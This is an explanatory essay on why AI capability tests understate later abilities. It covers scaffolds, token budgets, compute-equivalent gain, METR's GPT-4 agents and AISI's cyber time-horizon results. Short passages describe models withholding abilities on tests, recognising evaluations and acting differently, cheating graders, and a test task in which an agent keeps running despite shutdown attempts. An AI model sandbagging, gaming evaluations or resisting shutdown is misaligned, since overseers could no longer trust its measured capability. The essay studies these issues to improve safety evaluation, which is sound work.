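# Why AI capability tests understate what systems can later do, and what follows for safety triggers and forecasts

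## What a capability score records and what it leaves out

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things like write working software, answer questions about virology or break into a computer network. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests. Companies and regulators tie safety decisions to the results, and forecasters use them to judge how fast the field is moving. Every result comes from one set-up, with particular tools, instructions and limits on computing. The same model has often scored higher after someone improved the set-up or trained the model further.

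The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a task called The Last Ones, in which a model must work through a simulated computer network to a final objective, passing 32 milestones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the task would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes). If AISI had stopped every run at ten million tokens, it would have recorded only failures from the same models.

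### What goes into a test

The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and that is usually produced by learning from data. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a pretrained model may answer a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the text it learned from. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. The developer continues the next-word training on a smaller set of curated dialogues, and then commonly applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers steer further training. The result is a fixed set of numbers, the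 model's weights, which do not change until somebody trains the model again.

On its own, a model only returns text. It needs a scaffold to attack a network. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it acts or stops. Many sources call this a "harness". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser as typical tools. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a scaffold over many steps, with little human oversight.

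The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on one attempt, so it serves as a measure of the computing spent at test time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and the model's private reasoning. Other evaluators cap only the output, the number of turns or the hours, so readers may need to convert two published budgets before comparing them. Caps were a sensible choice because they keep tests affordable and comparable, and because extra budget rarely changed the result until late 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

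Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Further training can also elicit capabilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with better elicitation. A related term, post-training enhancement, covers any technique that improves performance after pretraining. Open Philanthropy uses it for both methods that change the weights and methods that change only how people use the model. The term is broader than what developers call "post-training" because it includes, for example, a better prompt that someone outside the company writes a year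 after release.

Two summary measures turn up constantly. One is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR reports for leading models. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that human time. With the curve taken over the logarithm of time, it has the form

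$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% time horizon: put *t* = *h* and the predicted chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. The measure describes the difficulty of the tasks, and has nothing to do with how long the AI itself works. Nor does it mean that every task at the horizon is a coin toss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

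The other measure is a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses 41 benchmarks. It estimates their relative difficulty from the results of models tested on more than one, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. An index is less affected by the quirks of any single test, but it still depends on the scaffolds and budgets used to produce the underlying scores.

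### Why one model has many scores

A score reported for GPT-5 records the result of one evaluation of one version of the model, under one protocol, on one date. A new version may score differently, as one would expect, but the same version may also score differently if the protocol changes, and this makes scores harder to interpret.

Evaluators choose the scaffold under time pressure. METR picks one for each new model by trying it on a small development set of tasks and fixing whatever spurious failures appear, then runs the full suite. Problems that don't appear on the small set remain and affect the score. Evaluators also choose the computing budget. AISI's researchers recommend treating capability as a curve over computing used, with any published score as one point on it. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the score is a lower bound. The score also depends on how many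 attempts the model gets and what it is told between them. McFadyen and colleagues ran the same tasks under two rules. Under one, the model was told whether each submitted answer was correct, and under the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. These are different tests, but a results table could easily list both under one name.

A score also depends on when it was measured, because scaffolds and prompts improve over time and testers revise the tests. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised the human time estimates for 26 of them. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to a mistake in the statistical model. The correction lowered the published 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, even though the AI models had not changed.

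For this reason, the *Singapore Consensus 2026* recommends that evaluators document the system version, the environment, the task specification, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria. Without these details, a reader can't tell what would have changed the score.

### Success and failure as evidence

An agent that gets through the simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that completing a task demonstrates the capability either way.

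An agent can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. It may have run out of tokens. It may also have met a CAPTCHA, hit a rate limit or got stuck on a badly built button, which Kapoor and colleagues count as obstacles incidental to the ability under test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is successfully showing it. A failed performance therefore does not imply missing competence. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further, arguing that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had called it a commonplace that tests set only a lower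 bound on capability.

Repeated failure is some evidence that a capability is absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test. They ask whether an evaluator who sees *k* successes in *n* independent trials can conclude that the true success rate is below some threshold *p*₀. In the simplest case, every trial fails. If the true rate were *p*₀, the chance of *n* straight failures would be (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, and the evaluator may reject that rate at the usual 5% level once this chance falls below 0.05. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row. METR runs each task six times, and by the same arithmetic, six failures out of six are still compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

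Even 299 failures are evidence only about the set-up that produced them. The trials all use one scaffold, one budget and one style of prompt, so the "true rate" they estimate is the rate under those conditions. More repetitions reduce the statistical error but not the elicitation gap.

Successes can mislead too. Test questions leak into training data, and an agent can sometimes satisfy an automatic grader without doing the work. A success may also show a narrower ability than the headline result suggests. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that picking the capital of Laos from four options is different evidence from naming it unaided, and that spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence of being able to help someone rescue a failed experiment. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* reports an account of capability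 on which a system has an ability only if it would *reliably* succeed when it tried, so one lucky run is not enough. That standard is probably too strict for safety purposes, since an attacker who needs to succeed only once has little need for reliability.

### Average performance and the determined user

Most benchmark scores are averages. Someone deploying a model can use them to estimate how it will do on a typical attempt at tasks like those in the test. An evaluator worried about misuse wants to know what a capable person could get out of the model with effort, which can differ greatly from its average performance.

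If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the benchmark records 0.05. But if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ, which is 64% for twenty attempts and over 99% for a hundred. Retrying helps only if the user can recognise a success, which is easy when code either runs or doesn't and much harder with, say, advice on a laboratory procedure. It also doesn't help if the true success rate is zero. The third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time may include both tasks with a true rate of zero and tasks where the rate was just low.

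A determined user will do more than rerun the model. METR (2024) warned that once a model is widely deployed, many users may try many approaches, and that it is hard to put a ceiling on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. A person can also solve a CAPTCHA by hand or restart a crashed scaffold, then let the agent continue. That is impractical across hundreds of benchmark tasks but takes little effort for someone who cares about only one. The best-case score therefore also varies by user. AISI's elicitation protocol separates malicious users by technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing, and each combination implies a different ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart add that for misuse, only the abilities people can draw out of a model matter, whereas a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator found.

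Benchmarks can also err on the high side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions, where tasks are messier and less precisely specified. The same score can overstate how useful a model will be in everyday work and understate what an expert with a large budget could make it do.

### Three reasons for a low reading

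A model's low score on a test of some dangerous ability can understate what the model could do for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

A score may understate what a system can do because the evaluator tried too little. A better scaffold already existed, or the evaluator could have afforded a larger budget, and a more skilled or patient team would have found the ability at the time of the test. More work can fix this, at least in principle. The evaluator can raise the budget until the score stops rising, try several scaffolds and read the transcripts for silly failures. No method certifies that elicitation is complete, so the evaluator has to stop at some point, but this work does help close the gap between the score and what the system can already do.

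A later score can also be higher because methods improved after the test. The weights stay the same, but someone devises a better scaffold or way of prompting, or tokens become cheap enough that a once prohibitive budget is ordinary. Barnett and Thiergart observe that scores on many benchmarks keep climbing steadily with the same underlying model. More careful testing cannot fix this, because the evaluator would have to apply techniques that nobody has yet invented. Forecasting the improvement is also difficult because, according to Open Philanthropy, the field does not yet understand how future enhancements will affect performance. The remaining options are to test again later or to allow a margin for improvement in advance. Testing again helps only while somebody can still act on the result. A company can restrict a model that it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that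 the public has already downloaded.

A low score can also mean that the model refused to use an ability or withheld it. Refusal is usually obvious from the transcript, and developers can avoid it by testing a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to decline harmful requests. Withholding is harder to detect because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. In 2024, METR raised the possibility that someone might modify a model to fail an evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant skill, and some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. When a model is withholding an ability, a bigger budget may only produce more wrong answers, so the evaluator needs methods designed to expose concealment.

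Safety policies have to rely on these flawed scores. The danger level is the real capability at which a given harm becomes feasible, and the trigger is the measured result at which a company or government has said it will act. The gap between them is the safety margin. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives two reasons for having one. The developer may be failing to draw out the model's full capability, and it may need months of warning before the model reaches the danger level.

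## The first estimates: Davidson's survey and METR's GPT-4 agents

In the winter of 2023–24, two groups tried to measure how much people could improve a model after pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published papers on post-training enhancements and converted the results to a common unit. METR ran its own experiment on agents built from GPT-4. The models in both studies are long obsolete, so the numbers are out of date, but the unit is still in use and METR's way of splitting the gain still helps when deciding how large a safety margin should be.

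### Compute-equivalent gain

Five extra points on a maths benchmark may be a bigger or smaller achievement than five extra points on a trivia quiz, so gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare directly. Models trained with more compute (more arithmetic operations) generally score higher, so Davidson and colleagues measured each improvement by how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain.

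Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then adds an enhancement that raises its score on a benchmark. Let *C′* be the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

To estimate *C′*, one needs to know how scores rise with compute. The simplest assumption is that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by *r* adds *a* points, and the enhancement adds *b* points, then

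$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=r^{\,b/a}$$

If ten times the compute adds 20 points and an enhancement adds 14, the gain is 10^(14/20), or about 5. In one of the survey's real cases, a model with roughly 200 times the compute of a smaller one scored 72% on a maths benchmark, and the smaller one scored 52%. A better way of training the program that checks solutions added 8 points, so its gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

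The papers often did not report enough model sizes to fit such a line. In those cases, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gives a minimum for the gain.

### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey sorted enhancements into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation.

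In Toolformer, an example of tool use, developers fine-tuned a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (individual weights) to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train.

In chain of thought, the best-known prompting method, the prompt includes a few worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On a benchmark of maths word problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than growing the model to 540 billion parameters did.

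The survey's measured example of scaffolding was Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which has the model try several actions, test its code, reflect on failures and continue along the branches that look promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, although GPT-4 took perhaps ten times as much compute to train. LATS tried five continuations at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice per continuation, so an answer could take 80 times the usual compute.

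Solution selection means generating many answers and choosing one. In the survey's example, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, the verifier, rated them. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the same kind of problem but had no verifier.

The last type, data generation, produces better material for fine-tuning. One team had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions in a Python interpreter, and trained the models on those that worked. Training the smallest model this way raised its score more than switching to the largest model in the family did. The score counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded.

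| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Self-written puzzles | over 22 | about 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000, which far more people could afford than could afford to train such a model. They worried that rules aimed at large training runs would miss this kind of improvement. But their compute figures leave out human work. The improved checker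 in the 200-fold example needed very little compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds a step.

### Weak points in the multipliers

Davidson and colleagues relied on existing papers rather than running experiments. The researchers behind those papers had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their own methods, and where a paper allowed several comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. Both kinds of selection push the figures up. But many of the figures are minimums, since an enhanced model that beats a larger one might have beaten a still larger one too.

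Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from chain of thought at about 9, using PaLM models. When they repeated the calculation with models from another developer, the gains on seven benchmarks were between 1.2 and 2. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the method gave a meaningless answer. The PaLM models had seen too little training data for their size, so the largest performed worse than it should have for its compute, which made anything that beat it look more impressive. The new benchmarks were also less mathematical, which probably explains part of the drop.

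Most gains were specific to a benchmark. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though it could call a translator. A method that let a model look up similar passages while predicting text had a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. A gain of 20 therefore does not mean that the whole model had become equivalent to one with 20 times the compute.

It is also unsafe to multiply the gains together. Two enhancements with gains of 5 and 10 would give a combined gain of 50 if they were independent, but Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns and had too little data to check. In the data they did have, the effect of adding a second enhancement varied widely. Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned maths and science papers, also used majority voting, where the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. By the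 survey's fitted lines, voting raised the combined gain from 5 to 6 on one maths benchmark, from 67 to 2,400 on another, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on a third. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line assumption.

The survey's unit often can't be applied to agents. A model without tools can never complete a task that requires it to run commands or operate laboratory equipment, however much training compute it gets, so there is no curve from which to read a gain. The survey could estimate a gain for LATS only because a model without tools can attempt HumanEval's problems. Evaluators who worry about AI systems acting on their own care most about the tasks for which the survey could give no figure.

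### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March, METR (2024) published an example protocol for evaluating autonomous AI systems. The evaluator measures a model, adjusts the score for what further elicitation or scaling might add, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of how big the adjustment should be, and METR made a first attempt to estimate it by measuring agents directly.

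METR built four scaffolds, roughly retracing its development work over the previous year. The basic one had a short prompt and let the model run Bash and Python. The second used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools. The third added browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

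METR changed one thing at a time. It first kept the basic scaffold and swapped the model, from the raw pretrained GPT-4 to the first public release and then to the June 2023 update. All three had the same pretraining, and therefore the same pretraining loss, so any difference between them came from what OpenAI did afterwards. METR then kept the June model and tried progressively more advanced scaffolds of its own.

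The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. Some required agents to repair broken servers, copy the behaviour of a simple web game, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering, estimation and other reasoning tasks made up 61% of the weight. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by then.

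With the basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points) and the June release on 30% (±6). METR reported the rise as 26 points (the one-point difference is due to rounding). METR's best agent gained about as much from running on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's improvements to the scaffold then raised the June release's success rate from 30% to 38% (±6), but this gain was not statistically significant.

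METR also tried two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent, so more software around a model does not guarantee a higher score.

The 26-point gain is well outside the statistical error, but its size is less certain. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more work would probably have raised its 5% score. METR had also picked tasks at a difficulty where it expected these agents to differ. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at something. Choosing tasks in these ways makes the gain look larger than it would on a broader set.

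The 8-point gain is harder to interpret. A rough calculation that treats the two error ranges as independent puts the true difference anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which allowed little besides training on example answers, and others might not face that restriction. METR also left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks might have had more room for easy improvement than METR's tasks, since OpenAI had less reason to train for them. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* says it seemed likely that significantly better results were possible, especially with access to the weights.

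### How the two gains bear on a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues found large gains nearly everywhere, while METR's extra work achieved little. Much of this difference comes from the models they started with. Many of the survey's comparisons began with models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which had received little or no training after pretraining, whereas METR's scaffold work began with a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and call tools.

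METR's results can be converted very crudely into the survey's unit, compute-equivalent gain. If GPT-4 took ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's post-training was worth about as much as that step, the post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of around 10. By the same rule, METR's 8-point gain is equivalent to 10^(8/26), or about 2. OpenAI has not published either compute figure, and METR thought it might have overestimated the gap between the two models, so only the contrast between 10 and 2 deserves any weight.

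An evaluator who tested the raw model would have needed a margin about as wide as a whole generation of models. One who tested the tuned model would have needed to cover only what was left. METR's protocol gives a way to see how much this matters. It sorts tasks into seven levels, each four times as long as the last, starting with tasks that take a person one to four minutes. The evaluator adds up the success rates on the seven levels to get a total *L*, and converts it to a horizon in hours:

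$$H=\frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

This measure is older than the fitted 50% horizon that METR now reports. If better elicitation added 8 points to the success rate on every level, *L* would rise by 0.56 and the horizon would roughly double. A gain of 26 points on every level would increase the horizon about twelvefold. A developer that had to act before its model could reach a ten-hour horizon would set the trigger between four and five hours in the first case and below one hour in the second. These figures are only an illustration. The average gain over all seven levels would probably have been smaller, because METR chose its tasks from the range where agents differed most.

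METR therefore told evaluators to fine-tune a model for instruction following, tool use and basic agency before testing it, and to reserve the margin for improvements that might come later. It regarded a month of unsuccessful effort by a developer's own team as moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a large effort, at least until general progress on agents made them easier. METR also wanted evaluators to declare that their margin was sufficient. Ideally, a second team would then try to improve on the score, and the forecast would be compared with what agents later achieved. These checks seem more useful than the declaration, since the first team has already tried everything it could think of.

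### Enhancements that developers now train into models

Several techniques that the survey counted as additions are now built into models. GPT-4 users used to add "let's think step by step" to their prompts, but further training has removed the need for this, according to Ho and Denain's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", whose developers use reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought itself. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain of this change at roughly 10, with a range from 1 to 100. A reasoning model's ordinary score already includes that gain, so asking it to reason step by step will not add the gain again.

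Tool use has also moved into training. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes training the model on generated demonstrations of tool use in simulated and real environments. The model also learns from judging its own outputs, which resembles using the survey's verifier during training.

Developers have started to do this with scaffolding too. In August 2025, Ho and Denain (Denain had worked on the 2023 survey) predicted that developers would stop writing fixed roles for teams of agents and would train models to organise the teams themselves. Six months later, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reported that a model trained this way could direct up to 100 sub-agents without predefined roles or hand-made workflows. On wide searches, the team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for single agents, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong items.

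Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, concluded that training models as coding agents now substitutes for much of the scaffolding that people used to design by hand. On machine-learning engineering tasks, with equal time and hardware, four elaborate open-source scaffolds did no better than one session of a simple coding agent when the model was strong. With a smaller model, one of the four did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error. METR also revisited the question of scaffolds in 2026, with newer models than GPT-4.

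Applying the 2023 multipliers to a current model would therefore count the same improvements twice. Elicitation still matters, however. Brilliantov and colleagues found that by far the largest effect came from letting the model read files and run its own code instead of only replying with text. An evaluator who tested a strong model only through a chat window would badly underrate it.

Evaluators also choose how much a model thinks at test time by setting how many tokens it can use. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributed roughly equal parts of the gain to reasoning training and to longer thinking, which increased the model's output by 10 to 20 times. The developer has fixed only the training by the time an evaluator receives the model.

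## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

AISI ran recent models with token budgets far above the usual ones to measure how much the budget matters. The extra tokens made almost no difference on some benchmarks, but on AISI's hacking tasks they raised the estimated time horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level maths problems), Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) and HealthBench (medical queries, with answers marked by a grading model against physicians' checklists). The study also reused AISI's earlier results,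 from a partly different set of models, on two cyber tests, The Last Ones and a suite of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden flag.

Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. The capture-the-flag tasks had 50 million and The Last Ones had 100 million. No model in the study could fit that much text in its context window, so the scaffold used context compaction. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier turns and continued from the summary.

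A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. After each answer, a standard prompt invited the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach. A second language model ended the run if the answers began to repeat. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. McFadyen and colleagues kept these methods simple to set a minimum that other testers could reproduce, and did not try to maximize each model's performance.

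The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget evaluators usually allow and the larger one. The last column shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the budget increase, so that gains can be compared across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
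| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues give margins of error of 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the gains. Their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, all public, and some may have been in newer models' training data.

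Scores rose by similar amounts on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's token budget grew by little more than a third. Its score was also still climbing at a good rate, whereas extra tokens had almost stopped helping on SWE-Bench Pro.

The measured gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, whereas extra budget added almost nothing when the comparison started from a higher budget. Readers often can't tell which case applies to a published score, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

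### The slope where the test stopped

A flat curve and a rising one can pass through the same final score. To tell them apart, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the budget cap *B* with the score at half that budget:

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here *y* is the percentage of tasks solved, and *g* is how many percentage points a tenfold increase in budget would add if the curve kept its slope.

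Suppose a model solves 59% of tasks with five million tokens and 62% with ten million. Doubling the budget added 3 points, which is equivalent to about 10 points per tenfold increase (3/0.301). Because the score was still rising, the evaluator should treat 62% as a lower bound. If the slope held, the model would score about 72% with 100 million tokens. It might not hold, since every curve must flatten before 100% and many flatten sooner.

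In the study, a curve counted as flat if its slope was below one point. By that test, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, all six models' curves flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' curves flattened early, while the later models generally kept improving.

A few runs can change this test's result for a single model. A slope below one point means the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs each, that is one or two runs out of 500. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, one late success in 60 runs gives a slope of about 5.5. The capture-the-flag result is more reliable because it holds for all ten models.

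Curves can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

Newer models generally got more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer models solving harder tasks, and solving them more consistently, rather than using fewer tokens. A low cap therefore tends to hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

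### When the model knows it is wrong

Letting the model submit repeated answers helped on all five main benchmarks, but on Humanity's Last Exam the gain depended heavily on feedback. Between the first answer and the last, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't.

Without feedback, a model usually settled on one answer and kept repeating it. McFadyen and colleagues found that 98% of runs without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 2% because it ran out of tokens. Learning that an answer was wrong gave the model a reason to look for another. Successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions on average than those without, so feedback mainly kept the model searching. Multiple-choice questions, where a model could have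 used feedback to find the right answer by elimination, had been removed.

In real use, such feedback is available only for some kinds of work. A programmer can run tests, a proof checker can reject a bad proof, and an intruder quickly finds out whether a stolen password works. But someone who asks an obscure chemistry question usually has nobody to check the answer.

For a user who gets no feedback, the 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is too high, because it averages gains of 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Even 8.3 is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and the user would still have to pick out the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. In a small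 pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

An evaluator can also divide the tokens among several independent runs. Splitting the full budget into ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any run solved it. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was about 3 percentage points. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

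On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, yet splitting the budget into separate attempts raised the share of queries with a good answer from 50% to 78%. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. Part of the rise is probably noise. The differences between the grading model's marks and those of stronger graders had a standard deviation of about 0.24, and McFadyen and colleagues counted any mark above 0.38 as good. They argue that the errors cancel because the grader was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. That works for an average, but taking the best of ten marks favours those that were too generous. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less likely to be noise, since its grader passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

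### Time horizons on hacking tasks

A larger token budget changed safety-relevant estimates most on the cyber tasks. AISI summarises results on these tasks with an 80% time horizon. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, although it accepts that this understates what they can do. At that budget, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

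AISI later recalculated the time horizons with up to 50 million tokens. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one other recent model. Newer models gained more, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Forecasts that extend this trend therefore depend on the token budget used in the tests.

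An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the size of the change. Going from 2 hours to 14 is a sevenfold increase, and

$$\log_2\frac{14}{2}\approx 2.8\text{ doublings},\qquad 2.8\times4.7\text{ months}\approx13\text{ months}$$

Raising the budget thus increased the estimate by about as much as 13 months of new models would have at the earlier pace. More recent models have improved faster. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a news report on the same work, gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days for these models at 2.5 million tokens, so 2.8 doublings would take six to eight months.

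Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect when it gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million. The model's 50% horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The data support "much longer than two hours" better than they support the figure of 14 hours. When AISI described its suite in May, the longest task took a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also wrote then that, without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate used a statistical fit that penalises extreme values, and with so few long tasks, the penalty may have influenced the result considerably.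 Some successes may also be spurious, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

A cap of 2.5 million tokens does not lower every result equally. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. The tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, roughly as

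$$\text{tokens}\propto(\text{human time})^{a},\qquad a\approx0.7\text{ to }1.0$$

If *a* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. The pattern held even among the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, which suggests that longer tasks require more tokens and that waste by the agents does not fully explain the pattern.

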